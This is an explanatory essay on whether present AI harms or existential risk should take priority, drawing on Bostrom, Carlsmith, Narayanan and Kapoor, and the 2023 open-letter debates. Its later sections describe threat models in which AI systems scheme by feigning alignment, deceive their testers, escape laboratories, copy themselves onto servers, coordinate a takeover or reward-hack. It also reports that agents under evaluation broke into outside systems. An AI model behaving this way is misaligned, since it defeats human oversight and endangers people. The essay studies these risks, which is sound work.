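# Whether Ordinary AI Harms or Existential Risk Should Come First

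## Ordinary AI harms, existential risk and the question of priority

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems already hurt people by turning down job applicants unfairly, making fraud cheaper and spreading false information. Some researchers think that a much more capable system could one day kill everyone or permanently take control of the world. Both worries are called "AI risk", and since 2023 the people who hold them have argued in public, sometimes bitterly, over which should come first.

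One ordinary AI harm is a hiring system that marks down qualified women. In 2014 a team at Amazon began to build software that would score job applicants from one to five stars. The engineers trained it on résumés the company had received over ten years, mostly from men. According to *Amazon scraps secret AI recruiting tool that showed bias against women* (2018), a Reuters report carried by Arab News, the software penalised résumés that contained the word "women's", as in "women's chess club", and those of graduates from two all-women's colleges. It also favoured verbs that male engineers tend to use, such as "executed". Amazon noticed the problem by 2015. Its engineers made the models neutral to those terms, but this did not guarantee that the models wouldn't discriminate in other ways, and the company had disbanded the team by the start of 2017. A new team then tried again, with a focus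 on diversity.

The existential worry is about a system that nobody can stop. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) imagines a superintelligent machine that is asked to solve a mathematical problem. It turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculating device, killing the person who asked. The example is simplified, but the reasoning behind it is more general. *On the troubled relation between AI ethics and AI safety* (Häggström, 2024) argues that it is possible to build a machine vastly better than humans at whatever it takes to gain control of the world, and that engineers may do so fairly soon. Unless they align the machine's goals closely with human values, it may end up pursuing quite different ones. Almost any goal would also give it a reason to resist being switched off, because it could not achieve the goal once it was off.

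Hardly anyone defends Amazon's biased hiring tool. Häggström, a mathematician who places himself mostly on the side of those worried about extinction, looked for people on that side who wanted to give work on bias lower priority, and found little beyond the occasional snide remark. The idea of an unstoppable machine is more disputed. Häggström quotes the AI critic Meredith Whittaker, who dismissed it as "a fantastical, adrenalizing ghost story". The remedies also differ. Amazon could scrap its tool and start over, but if nobody can switch a system off once it exists, the obvious precaution is not to build it. Some of those who fear extinction therefore want AI development to stop.

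### What the two terms cover

Ordinary AI harms are harms from AI systems that leave society able to notice the damage, repair it and compensate victims. They include bias, fraud, misinformation, job loss and unsafe chatbots. "Ordinary" describes what society can still do afterwards, not how much the victim suffers.

Bostrom's 2002 paper sorts risks by scope (how many people they threaten) and intensity (how badly). A risk is "endurable" if the people it strikes can recover or cope, and "terminal" if it kills them or cripples them irreversibly. A self-driving car that kills a pedestrian is terminal for the pedestrian and endurable for everyone else. Bostrom counts a conventional world war and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade as endurable global risks, but adds that endurable does not mean acceptable.

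Bostrom defines existential risks as those that are both global and terminal, meaning that the adverse outcome would "annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The definition does not depend on how probable that outcome is. Bostrom counted the first atomic test as an existential risk because some people at the time feared it might ignite the atmosphere, even though physicists now know it could not have.

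Bostrom (2013), in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, later divided the grid more finely and named four ways for humanity to lose its future. The best known is extinction. Humanity might also stagnate permanently, for instance under a stable world regime that blocks all further technology. It might reach technological maturity in an irreparably flawed form, or reach it in good shape and then ruin its prospects. With these additions, the definition begins to depend on a view of what the future is for, because Bostrom measures potential largely by "technological maturity", a level of economic productivity and control over nature close to the maximum attainable. Someone who does not share that ideal can agree that extinction would be an existential catastrophe and still be unconcerned about a civilisation that stops advancing.

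### Why "near-term" and "long-term" mislead

Writers often call the two concerns near-term and long-term. In *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020) examined how researchers used these labels and found that they combine four separate scales, which are capabilities (whether the harm comes from today's AI or from something far more advanced), impacts (whether the effects fall now or much later), certainty (how well people understand the problem) and extremity (how large it could get). A harm can fall anywhere on each scale. The table gives rough positions for four harms, though experts would dispute some of them.

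| Harm | Capabilities | Impacts | Certainty | Extremity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A hiring tool marks down women | Today's AI | Immediate | High | Many individuals |
| Biased algorithms entrench inequality | Today's AI | Generations | Moderate | Whole societies |
| AI advances weaken democracy | Today's AI and somewhat better | Years to generations | Low to moderate | Whole societies, perhaps most of the world |
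| A superintelligent system takes control | Far more advanced AI | Date unknown, then permanent | Experts disagree | All of humanity |

Entrenched inequality fits both of the old labels, "near-term" and "long-term", because its cause exists today and its effects could outlast everyone now alive. Prunkl and Whittlestone worried that researchers would neglect such problems because neither camp claimed them, and they placed most of their own work in this category.

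The labels have also led people to argue past each other. In 2016 the computer scientist Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom's warnings with a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Allan Dafoe and Stuart Russell replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on it arriving soon. Prunkl and Whittlestone suggest that Etzioni and Bostrom actually disagreed about how important and tractable it was to work on the problem now.

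They also suggest that there is a trade-off between certainty and extremity, and that it may be a central cause of the divide. Researchers who want certainty study systems that exist, while those who want to prevent the largest losses have to accept more speculation. The machine-learning researcher Andrew Ng argued for the first approach when he compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

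Häggström points out that the most ambitious forecast of 2020 put the median date for transformative AI about three decades away, whereas by 2024 many estimates had fallen to less than ten years. He proposes that people stop saying "long-term" for something that leading experts expect within the decade. He has a point. The labels "near-term" and "long-term" are now nearly reversed, because a biased algorithm's effects on inequality may well take longer to play out than transformative AI takes to arrive.

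### Four meanings of "priority"

When people say that one concern should take priority over another, they may mean any of four things.

Priority may mean moral weight, that is, how much it matters if the thing happens. Bostrom's 2013 paper argues that existential risk has priority in this sense. He proposes a rule of thumb, maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He offers it for people acting out of impersonal concern for humankind as a whole, and concedes that there are other moral ends.

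Urgency is about what has to happen first. Sætra and Danaher (2023), in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, give the example of a chemical company that faces spills today and a more distant threat to its entire way of doing business. The spills cannot wait, even though the threat to the business is bigger. A competent board works on both and does not need to decide which is "the" priority.

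Priority also concerns the share of resources each problem gets, including money, researchers, journalists' attention and legislators' time. Sætra and Danaher report the AI researcher Mark Riedl's argument that funding and attention are limited, which would force people to choose which problems to worry about. A grave problem can still deserve a modest share if nobody yet knows how to put more to good use.

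The remaining sense is the authority to halt development, where the two concerns differ most sharply. The Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on every AI laboratory to stop training its most powerful systems for at least six months. In 2025 the institute, a non-profit, went further with a statement calling for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and strong public support for building it. The statement's website lists more than 134,000 signatories.

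A single person can rank existential risk differently in each sense. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI, has described the replacement of humans by smarter machines as a more serious threat than bias and discrimination. In the same sentence, which Häggström quotes, he added that bias and discrimination are happening now and "need to be confronted urgently". An official's rankings could differ even more. She might believe that extinction would be the worst possible outcome, but that the dangerous systems are thirty years off and nobody yet knows what useful research on them would look like. She would then put existential risk first for moral weight and last for urgency, and give it a small share of her budget. She might still want a regulator with the legal power to stop a training run, since such a power costs little until it is needed.

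Agreeing that a risk is real also doesn't settle what to do about it. Sætra and Danaher list the standard options of risk managers, who can tolerate a risk, treat it, transfer it to somebody else or terminate the activity that causes it. A company could accept that a warning of extinction is sincere and still choose to tolerate the risk for now.

### How the two concerns became rivals

Bostrom's 2002 paper covered superintelligence as one of many risks, alongside nuclear war, engineered viruses and nanotechnology. Its lasting contribution to the AI debate was the claim that existential risks need separate treatment, in part because nobody can manage them by trial and error.

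Fourteen years later, a group of machine-learning researchers took almost the opposite approach. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) presented safety as a matter of accidents, in which a system built for a designer's objective produces harmful and unexpected results. The paper illustrated five problems with an imaginary robot that cleans offices.

- It knocks over a vase because that is the quicker route (negative side effects).
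- Its designers reward it for an absence of visible mess, so it disables its own vision (reward hacking).
- It has to treat a stray sweet wrapper differently from a stray phone, and it cannot keep asking people what they have lost (scalable oversight).
- It experiments with ways of mopping, one of which involves a wet mop and an electrical socket (safe exploration).
- It learns its habits in an office and carries them onto a factory floor, where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

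The problems Amodei and colleagues describe do not require a superintelligence. They wrote that talk of extreme scenarios could lead to "unnecessarily speculative discussions that lack precision", and that it was usually more productive to start with practical problems in current methods. They also expected those problems to matter more as systems gained autonomy, since a machine with direct control over an industrial process can do harm that people cannot necessarily correct.

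*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* also expressed strong support for work on privacy, security and fairness, but treated these as a different class of problem. That division looks doubtful. Amazon's engineers built software to find the best job candidates, but it favored men, which fits the paper's own definition of an accident. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited* (2024) pursued a similar idea by matching three of the original paper's problems to real deployments to find what the technical categories had missed.

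By then two research communities had formed. People in AI ethics study what present systems do to society: bias, deepfakes, privacy, intellectual property and the energy data centres use. People in AI safety study the failures of increasingly capable systems, with a strong emphasis on who stays in control, and existential risk is their characteristic concern. The fields overlap, and plenty of work on language models belongs to both. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson said in 2022 that until a few months earlier he had thought the two names were near-synonyms, but had since learned that the communities "despise each other". Häggström thinks this exaggerates the hostility, though by less than he would like. Sætra and Danaher also see a difference in temperament, with safety researchers mostly comfortable assigning probabilities and impacts to every risk, and many in ethics regarding the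 choice of which risks to count as political from the start.

The quarrel became public in March 2023 with the Future of Life Institute's open letter. Its signatories, eventually more than 31,000, wanted a pause on AI systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. If the laboratories would not agree, they wanted governments to impose a moratorium. The institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) explained that the pause would not affect other AI research or products already on the market.

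The letter cited "Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the dangers of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two co-authors. The four replied on 31 March in a statement published by the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR, 2023). They accused the signatories of focusing on hypothetical risks while ignoring the exploitation of workers, data theft, the spread of synthetic media and the concentration of power. They asked for transparency rules and for companies to be accountable for their products' outputs. One of the four, Margaret Mitchell, objected in Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research* that the letter "asserts a set of priorities" that benefits the Future of Life Institute's supporters.

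The critics overstated their case when they complained that the letter addressed none of the ongoing harms. The signatories had named propaganda and job loss among their worries, and had asked for watermarks on synthetic media and liability when AI causes harm. But the critics were right that the letter contained nothing about workers or data. Both sides wanted regulation, including some of the same measures. They disagreed most about why it was needed and whether a halt to training should be the main demand.

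The Center for AI Safety published a much shorter text, the *Statement on AI Risk*, on 30 May 2023. DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023) noted that its preamble was more than twice as long as the statement itself. The statement called for treating possible extinction from AI as "a global priority alongside other societal-scale risks such as pandemics and nuclear war". Hinton signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. So did two of the six people behind *Concrete Problems*, Dario Amodei and John Schulman, who had once advised against leading with extreme scenarios. The statement did not specify what kind of priority this should be.

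Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) pointed out that gap in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, a reply published on fast.ai the same day. They argued that a global priority has to be urgent as well as important. If the signatories believed that existing systems or their immediate successors might kill everyone, they wrote, the executives among them should shut down their data centres at once and hand everything over to governments. The executives were not doing this, so most of them presumably thought that runaway AI was still some way off, and the harms already under way should therefore come first.

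This is hard to dodge as a test of sincerity, but as an argument about urgency it leaves out lead time. If it takes fifteen years to learn how to control a dangerous system, a system fifteen years away is urgent today. Lazar and colleagues wanted the extreme risks to stay in the conversation without dominating it. They also asked whether a democratic majority anywhere supports creating such systems at all, which comes close to the demand for a halt, though on democratic grounds.

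*Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today*, a *Nature* editorial from June 2023, was blunter. It objected that talk of an all-powerful machine spurs nations to race for it, which benefits technology firms, and lets a homogeneous group of executives and technologists dominate the debate. Both objections concern the effects of talking about extinction, so either could hold even if the danger were real. A later section examines the further, empirical claim that such talk draws attention away from present harms.

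The editorial quickly drew replies. *Nature on AGI risk* (2023), a post on the economics blog Marginal Revolution, complained that the editors had dismissed the risk without engaging with it. In *AI Poses Doomsday Risks*, Brauner and Chan (2023) argued in TIME that doomsday risks were no reason to keep quiet about present harms. Price and Connelly (2023), in *Nature and the Machines*, singled out the editorial's closing lines, which contrast "fearmongering narratives about existential risks" with serious discussion of "actual risks". In their abstract, they object that an influential journal had told people to stop worrying without considering the consequences if it was wrong.

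## Why errors that cannot be corrected call for a different response

How much an error about an AI system matters depends partly on whether anyone can correct it afterwards. With most products, such as cars and medicines, someone can. When a product fails, people notice and work out the cause. The company then repairs or withdraws it, victims receive compensation (at least in principle), and a regulator writes a rule to prevent the same failure. The case for treating existential risk differently starts from the claim that this process would break down.

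### How ordinary harms get fixed

The software company Epic supplied hospitals with a tool that predicted which patients were developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor write in the Knight Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025) that the tool seemed highly accurate in internal tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of sepsis cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms.

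Someone can detect a failure like this only by comparing the predictions with what happened to the patients, and finding the cause requires knowing what information went into the model. One of the inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. The model had been partly copying the doctors' own diagnoses, and that clue was missing when a hospital wanted an early warning.

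Repair requires a developer who can still change the product and customers who can manage without it in the meantime. Once engineers know about the antibiotics problem, they can drop that input, retrain the model and test it on new patients. Sometimes the quickest repair is to switch the product off. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google took its Gemini image generator offline for more testing in early 2024, after it produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures.

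Compensation is often harder to get. It takes a claimant, a defendant with money and a court that can connect the injury to the product. The family of a patient whose sepsis went unnoticed might have to show that a timely alert would have changed the treatment.

A new rule needs a regulator with the power to enforce it. The Flash Crash of 2010, a sudden market plunge in which automated trading probably played a part, was followed by new curbs on trading, including circuit breakers that interrupt it in an emergency. Regulators can also take away a self-driving car company's licence. Cruise lost its licence, and Narayanan and Kapoor think this was a big part of why it fell behind its rival Waymo.

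The process of correcting errors after a failure can also stall. Many people blame social media's recommendation algorithms for various social problems, but researchers still dispute how much harm the algorithms cause, and regulators have been slow to act. Still, a regulator who gets better evidence in ten years can act on it then. Correction depends on someone surviving the failure with the power to act. When a patient dies of undetected sepsis, the hospital can't undo the death, but it can still improve how it detects sepsis in later patients.

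### When the routine stops at the failure

Bostrom argued in a 2002 paper that existential risks leave no opportunity to learn from errors. People learned to manage earlier dangers because survivors could draw lessons from them. His examples are car accidents, the Bhopal and Chernobyl disasters, epidemics and two world wars. After human extinction, nobody would be left to detect the failure. If machines had instead taken permanent control, people might understand what had gone wrong but be unable to fix it.

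Bostrom concluded that society has to anticipate existential threats and act decisively to prevent them, accepting the expense and moral drawbacks of doing so. He also doubted that existing institutions would manage this. Nobody has witnessed an existential disaster, so people may fear one far too much or too little. Markets may also underprovide protection, because everyone benefits from it whether or not they pay.

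That argument applies to asteroids as much as to AI. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned about superintelligent machines for decades, made a version specific to AI, quoted in Carlsmith (2024), *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*. He wrote that people have to get alignment (giving AI systems goals that are safe for humans) right on the "first critical try", meaning the first time they run a system so capable that it would kill everyone if it were unaligned. One of his examples is a machine that could get onto the internet without permission and build something smarter than itself on the computers it hacked. He thought humanity would work out how to align such systems within a hundred years if it could retry as often as it liked.

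Yudkowsky wrote in the same passage that people can gather "all sorts of information beforehand" from less powerful systems, though readers sometimes take him to mean that such experiments are useless. He worries that the information won't be enough. He has since compared the problem to NASA's Mars Observer. NASA had flown earlier probes, could test equipment on the ground and knew the relevant physics. It still lost contact with the spacecraft in August 1993, three days before it was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess afterwards was that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked into the feed lines and built up there over eleven months of weightlessness, which no test on Earth had fully reproduced. NASA lost more than $800 million but could still build other probes.

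Joe Carlsmith, who wrote his essay while working at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, thinks the phrase "first critical try" needs careful handling. Anyone who drinks from a new bottle of water is making a critical try, since the water might contain a deadly poison, but people drink it anyway because that is so unlikely. Carlsmith also imagines a small scientific experiment next to a supervolcano. If it set off an eruption that wiped out humanity, nobody would learn from the mistake, but this is a poor reason to cancel an experiment that is almost certainly safe. Deciding how to respond to an irreversible failure therefore also requires some estimate of how likely it is, which a later section discusses.

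Carlsmith also points out that people sometimes get complicated things right the first time. The moon landing worked because engineers had practised in similar, lower-stakes situations until they were confident enough to go ahead. He thinks the central worry about AI is that this kind of practice won't be good enough. That claim is separate from the claim that failure would be final, and it needs its own defence.

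A developer can even pass a critical test without having solved the problem. Suppose it can't tell whether its new system is "scheming", which means pretending to be aligned to gain power later. The usual training methods may not produce schemers, and then releasing the system would turn out fine. Carlsmith still finds it extremely scary to release it without knowing.

### Four ways AI systems could gain the upper hand

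Carlsmith makes "critical" more precise using the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, a position from which AI systems could disempower humanity if they tried. The first critical try comes when AI systems first reach this position. Before then, a takeover would fail, but afterwards people are safe only as long as the systems don't choose to attempt one.

Carlsmith distinguishes four versions of this advantage, which leave people with different amounts of room to correct a mistake. (An AI "agent" here is a system that pursues goals by taking actions.)

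| Type of advantage | What would lead to catastrophe | Room for correction |
|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One agent tries to take over | None after it tries |
| Coordination | A group of agents all try, and work together | People can prevent it by stopping the agents from coordinating |
| Short-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately within a short period | Little time to deal with one before the next |
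| Long-term correlation | Many agents seek power separately over a long period | Time to notice and contain each one |

The unilateral case is closest to Yudkowsky's picture, and Carlsmith thinks people should try to prevent it. They could spread power widely enough, and keep defences strong enough, that no single system could defeat everyone else. This would be difficult if one system improved itself much faster than the rest of the world could respond.

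A coordination advantage is harder to avoid because the obvious defence against a powerful AI is another powerful AI. A company might need superintelligent security software to keep out a superintelligent hacker, and an army might need AI to face an opponent that has it. These systems might be able to take over together even if none could do so alone. Carlsmith suggests relying more on tools that aren't agents, and on technologies whose workings humans can verify. He also suggests denying agents the private channels they would need to plan together, though he doubts this would stop highly superintelligent ones.

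Correlation doesn't require agents to communicate. Carlsmith describes an AI agent that escapes from a laboratory and copies itself onto servers in one country, and another that does the same elsewhere without knowing about the first. People may have dealt with one escape before the other begins if the two happen six months apart, but may not have if they happen days apart. Many agents are unlikely to choose the same moment by chance, but a war or natural disaster could give them all the same opportunity. One agent's visible rebellion could also prompt others to join in, hoping for a share of the spoils.

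The number of chances to learn from failure therefore varies. In a long series of separate escapes, people can survive and study each early failure, much like the sepsis tool's. A unilateral advantage gives them no such chance, although Carlsmith adds that the advantage comes in degrees. A system with a ten per cent chance of success might try and fail, and its developers would learn a great deal. But a system that can judge its own chances has a reason to wait for better ones. Getting through one critical try would not end the risk either, because somebody may then build a more powerful system.

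A commenter on Carlsmith's essay objected that humans could lose meaningful control before any AI had such an advantage, by starting a process that they could stop but in practice wouldn't. For example, companies could hand one decision after another to AI systems because their competitors were doing so. A later section examines this more gradual kind of existential risk.

### The argument from checkpoints

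Some critics accept that a catastrophe would be final but expect plenty of warning. In *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk*, a 2023 article in the magazine Noema, Richards, Agüera y Arcas (a vice president at Google) and two colleagues assume for the sake of argument that someone builds a superintelligence, and ask how it could exterminate humanity. They say that one species wipes out another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing the environment. In their view, AI cannot currently do any of these.

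AI depends on people to mine metals, run power plants, make chips and lay cables. A superintelligence would presumably realise this and want to keep people alive, at least until machines could do all that work. A fully automated economy is a long way off, and robotics is advancing more slowly than software. A superintelligence that controlled weapons of mass destruction could kill a great many people, but governments would first have to build autonomous weapons of that kind. Richards and colleagues call these stages "checkpoints" because people would see the danger growing at each one and could step in.

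They conclude that extinction by AI doesn't deserve to be a global priority now, although some research on it is worthwhile. In the terms set out earlier, this is a claim about urgency and the share of resources. They also consider whether an AI might trick people into building power plants or using weapons on its behalf. In response, they propose working on existing manipulation by teaching people about AI and developing software against scams and misinformation.

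The point about dependence is weaker than it looks, because dependence gives a superintelligence a reason to keep humans alive but no reason to leave them in charge. Farmers depend on their cattle and still control them. A species kept alive to maintain power stations would have permanently lost its potential, which Bostrom counts as an existential catastrophe.

Swoboda and colleagues set the argument out formally, drawing on similar remarks by other critics. The psychologist Steven Pinker had written that the way to deal with a doomsday computer was not to build one. Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, asked in 2016 whether humans wouldn't notice an AI trying to wipe them out and turn the computers off. (By 2023 he was warning of existential risk himself, mainly from malicious use.) In the reconstruction, a superintelligence has to pass several checkpoints before it can threaten humanity:

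- People decide to build it.
- They give up control of the resources it needs.
- They fully automate the economy.
- They give it access to weapons of mass destruction.
- They fail to shut it down once it becomes a threat.

The argument then needs the premise that people can intervene at any checkpoint they reach.

Swoboda and colleagues reject this premise for every checkpoint after the superintelligence exists. They say it would by definition be far better than humans at planning and persuasion. It could earn money on financial markets, gain control of weapons by hacking, and hide copies of itself in many places. Power grids and banks might also come to depend on it so heavily that switching it off would cause chaos.

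These replies are easiest to defend when they assume the most capable system imaginable. A very capable system that falls short of that might still need a factory that refuses its order, or leave traces that an engineer notices. The later checkpoints therefore have some value while AI is dangerous but can still be defeated, and how much value depends on how long that period lasts.

Swoboda and colleagues find the earliest checkpoint, the decision to build, more promising. They see the Future of Life Institute's 2023 call for a six-month pause as an attempt to use it. One of them, Risto Uuk, works at the institute. But people would have to recognise that they were about to build something dangerous, and then agree to stop. New abilities can appear in AI models without warning, and the tools researchers use to look inside models can produce plausible but wrong explanations. Competition also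 rewards companies for playing down the danger, and no leading laboratory joined the pause.

This last piece of evidence is weaker than the others. A company that didn't believe its next model was dangerous had little reason to stop, so its refusal doesn't show what it would do if it were convinced. Some companies did interrupt training in 2026 after safety incidents, which a later section covers. But stopping after an incident is still trial and error, because it depends on someone surviving the incident.

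The argument from Richards and colleagues may support giving existential risk a small budget today, but it also calls for someone with the authority to stop research later, since a checkpoint is only useful if someone can enforce it. This is awkward for them because they present nuclear-style government control of AI research as an outcome that most researchers would not want.

### AI as a normal technology

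Narayanan and Kapoor go further and question whether AI will ever escape control. They call it a "normal technology", important in the way electricity and the internet are. They think people can and should stay in charge of it as a tool, and that doing so requires neither drastic policies nor technical breakthroughs. This is the median outcome they expect, and they say they can't be certain of it.

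Much of their case rests on the difference between inventing a method, building products with it and getting people to use them. Invention can be quick, but adoption usually takes decades, because organisations have to change how they work. Electricity hardly showed up in productivity statistics for nearly forty years after Thomas Edison's first central power station opened. Factory owners saw the gains only after they redesigned their buildings around production lines. In August 2024, 40 per cent of American adults were using generative AI, but their use accounted for between 0.5 and 3.5 per cent of working hours.

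Adoption tends to be slower still where mistakes are dangerous. Narayanan and Kapoor looked at about fifty uses of software that predicts individuals' behavior for purposes such as criminal sentencing or insurance, and found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. Self-driving cars took more than twenty years to develop because safety limited how far engineers could expand each round of testing. If the risks of AI come mainly from using it rather than inventing it, as Narayanan and Kapoor believe, society is likely to encounter its failures on a small scale first and have time to respond.

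*AI is Not Normal Technology* argues that AI's impacts could arrive gradually without AI being a normal technology. The objection has some force, because a technology can spread slowly through hospitals and law firms while its most advanced version, held by one laboratory, behaves unlike a normal technology such as electricity. Average adoption is a good guide to effects on employment, but a catastrophe might need only one system or one user.

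Kapoor and Narayanan accept part of this argument in the Knight Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (2026), a reply to the journalist Derek Thompson, who had agreed with them about jobs but not about safety. They concede that an attacker doesn't have to wait while organisations slowly adopt AI. The danger from deliberate misuse, they say, depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more, and on how well society can cope with attacks.

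Kapoor and Narayanan prefer a policy of resilience, "the capacity of a system to withstand and adapt to harm". When computer worms spread through the internet and caused billions of dollars of damage, governments didn't restrict access to computers. Companies paid people to report security flaws, improved their browsers and operating systems, and got better at distributing fixes. For biological attacks, Kapoor and Narayanan suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and tracking dangerous materials. These measures help whether or not the attacker used AI.

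They contrast this with nonproliferation, which means keeping dangerous AI out of most people's hands. Nonproliferation has worked to some extent for nuclear weapons because bombs need enriched uranium, which is hard to obtain. AI has no equivalent bottleneck, and they estimate that publicly available models are only months behind the best ones. Effective enforcement would therefore require governments to control which models people may publish or use, and a single breakthrough in cheap training could still defeat it. A society that had relied on nonproliferation and neglected its other defences would be worse off when it failed.

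Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have invested far too little in resilience, and they don't expect the transition to go smoothly by default. Schools, hospitals and power grids remain badly defended. In the early years of the internet, fifteen-year-olds took down major shopping sites and search engines.

Carlsmith also recommends resilience, up to a point. Strong, widespread defences would make it harder for any single system to gain a unilateral advantage. The disagreement starts when those defences consist of AI. Narayanan and Kapoor want defenders to have powerful AI tools, which makes good sense for finding software flaws. But if the tools became autonomous agents on which everyone depended, they could also become the group with a coordination advantage. If an attack succeeded completely, resilience would not help, because recovery also depends on having people left who can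 act.

### Whether safe tests carry over

Narayanan and Kapoor expect dangerous systems to fail while the stakes are still low. They imagine a robot told to fetch paperclips from the shop as quickly as possible. If it took the order literally, it might ignore traffic laws or steal the paperclips, and its owners would shut it down and redesign it. It would never be put in charge of a factory, since organisations only trust a system with important decisions once it has handled smaller ones reliably.

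Testing would catch a clumsy robot. People who worry about a first critical try have in mind a more capable system that behaves well because it predicts that it would lose a fight with humans. Yudkowsky compares testing such a system to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether they can be trusted with a billion. The loan wouldn't show this, because both an honest person and a thief waiting for the billion would repay the ten dollars.

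Narayanan and Kapoor regard deception as an important but ordinary engineering problem. Researchers already test for it, and some leading models have shown it to a degree. Defenders can examine a system's internals, which they cannot do with a human thief's brain. They can also use other AI systems to help detect deceit and put several layers of protection around the system. But as Swoboda and colleagues warn, the inspection tools can mislead, and a method that exposes today's deceptive models might miss models that are better at deceiving.

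Failures may also happen before deployment. The agent in Carlsmith's example escapes from a laboratory, where slow adoption by customers offers no protection. In 2026, agents that companies were still evaluating broke into outside organisations' systems (described in a later section). These were ordinary harms in the sense used here, because the victims and developers could still investigate and respond, but they happened before the checks that come with gradual adoption could apply.

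The case for a different response therefore needs three premises. AI systems must at some point gain a decisive strategic advantage, alone or together. There must be a real chance that they would use it. And what people learn from weaker systems beforehand must not be enough to reduce that chance to an acceptable level. Yudkowsky is confident of all three. Carlsmith thinks the first is likely if development continues unabated, at least in the form where AI systems gain the advantage together, but he does not take a position in this essay on how difficult alignment is.

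Richards and colleagues' argument depends on people recognising the danger at some checkpoint while they can still stop it, and being willing to stop it. Narayanan and Kapoor can reject the first premise by arguing that humans will keep control of even very advanced AI. They can also reject the third, but only if failures first appear where people can survive them and the lessons hold for later systems. Evidence that AI spreads slowly through the economy supports both positions only indirectly.

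The case for stopping development also depends on the premise that a halt would do more good than harm. Kapoor and Narayanan demand strong justification for restrictions that are based on anticipated harm, fall on companies rather than attackers, or bypass normal democratic procedure. They fear that emergency powers would grow with each new technology. But they also give the example of encryption software. The American government once restricted its export and even opened a criminal investigation of a programmer who had released some. Court rulings and later governments undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. A mistaken ban on advanced AI could do far more harm than those restrictions did, but people could correct it as long as they could still remove the officials who imposed it.

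## How the size of the loss affects the ranking

Irreversibility is a reason to prevent a catastrophe rather than plan to repair it, but many irreversible losses are small. How much prevention is worth also depends on how large the loss would be and how much the money spent would reduce the chance of it.

### Two programmes and one budget

In an invented example, a foundation can afford only one of two equally expensive programmes. Programme A replaces faulty hospital software and is certain to save 5,000 lives. Programme B pays for research that lowers the chance of human extinction by one in a million.

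The foundation can compare the programmes by expected value, which means multiplying the value of each possible outcome by its probability and adding up the results. About 8.2 billion people are alive today, so lowering by one in a million the chance that they all die is worth 8,200 lives on average, and Programme B ranks higher.

A small change in the estimate reverses this ranking. If the research lowers the chance of extinction by only one in two million, it saves an expected 4,100 lives and Programme A ranks higher. The programmes tie when the reduction is 5,000 divided by 8.2 billion, or about 6 in 10 million. Nobody can measure the risk of extinction that precisely, so two foundations with identical values could rank the programmes differently because one guessed twice as high as the other.

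Programme B will also almost certainly save nobody, because in all but one case in a million, humanity would have survived or died out with or without it. Programme A's certainty doesn't raise its expected value, which depends only on the average outcome.

### Counting people who don't exist yet

The foundation has so far counted only people alive now. Bostrom adds everyone who might live later. He starts from the philosopher Derek Parfit's comparison of peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much greater, because survivors could rebuild. Civilisation is only a few thousand years old, and the Earth will stay habitable for perhaps another billion years.

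If at least a billion people can live on Earth at any time during those billion years, there could be 10^16 (ten million billion) future lives of normal length. Programme B would then be worth ten billion lives, two million times as many as Programme A. Programme A would rank higher only if the research lowered the chance of extinction by less than one in two trillion. Disagreements about the exact effect of the research decided the ranking before, but they hardly matter here.

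Bostrom gets this result by assuming that lives usually have positive value, that this value adds up, and that it makes no difference when a person lives or whether they exist yet. He presents these assumptions as a simplified version of one class of moral theories and doesn't try to prove them. Philosophers dispute the last one in particular. In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) cites some who hold that adding happy people does not make the world better, and others who worry that our descendants might suffer. Someone who agrees with the first group can still regard extinction as the worst disaster in history, because it would kill 8.2 billion people, but would again value Programme B at about 8,200 lives.

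Bostrom's maxipok rule follows from the larger count, since if the future is worth so much more than anything else at stake, avoiding existential catastrophe comes first. In an earlier paper, which Forethought's *Beyond Existential Risk* quotes, he wrote more emphatically that for utilitarians who add up welfare and are neutral about risk, minimising existential risk should be "priority number one, two, three and four".

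Maxipok differs from the better-known rule of choosing the action with the best worst case. Bostrom points out that extinction is always possible, since a cosmic accident that began in a remote galaxy could destroy the Earth at any moment. The worst case is therefore extinction whatever people do, and anyone following the better-known rule would do best to enjoy the time left.

Some philosophers who share Bostrom's concern for the distant future reject his rule, maxipok. In Forethought's *Against Maxipok* (2026), MacAskill and Assadi imagine a strong world government that would cut the risk of extinction from 1 per cent to zero, but would also lock in authoritarian control and make all future civilisation 5 per cent less valuable. Under maxipok, the government is the better choice, but the expected value of the future is higher without it, at 99 per cent of its full value compared with 95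 per cent. Bostrom himself called maxipok "at best" a rule of thumb. The example matters for AI because a body strong enough to police every laboratory in the world might also be hard to remove.

### The case without future generations

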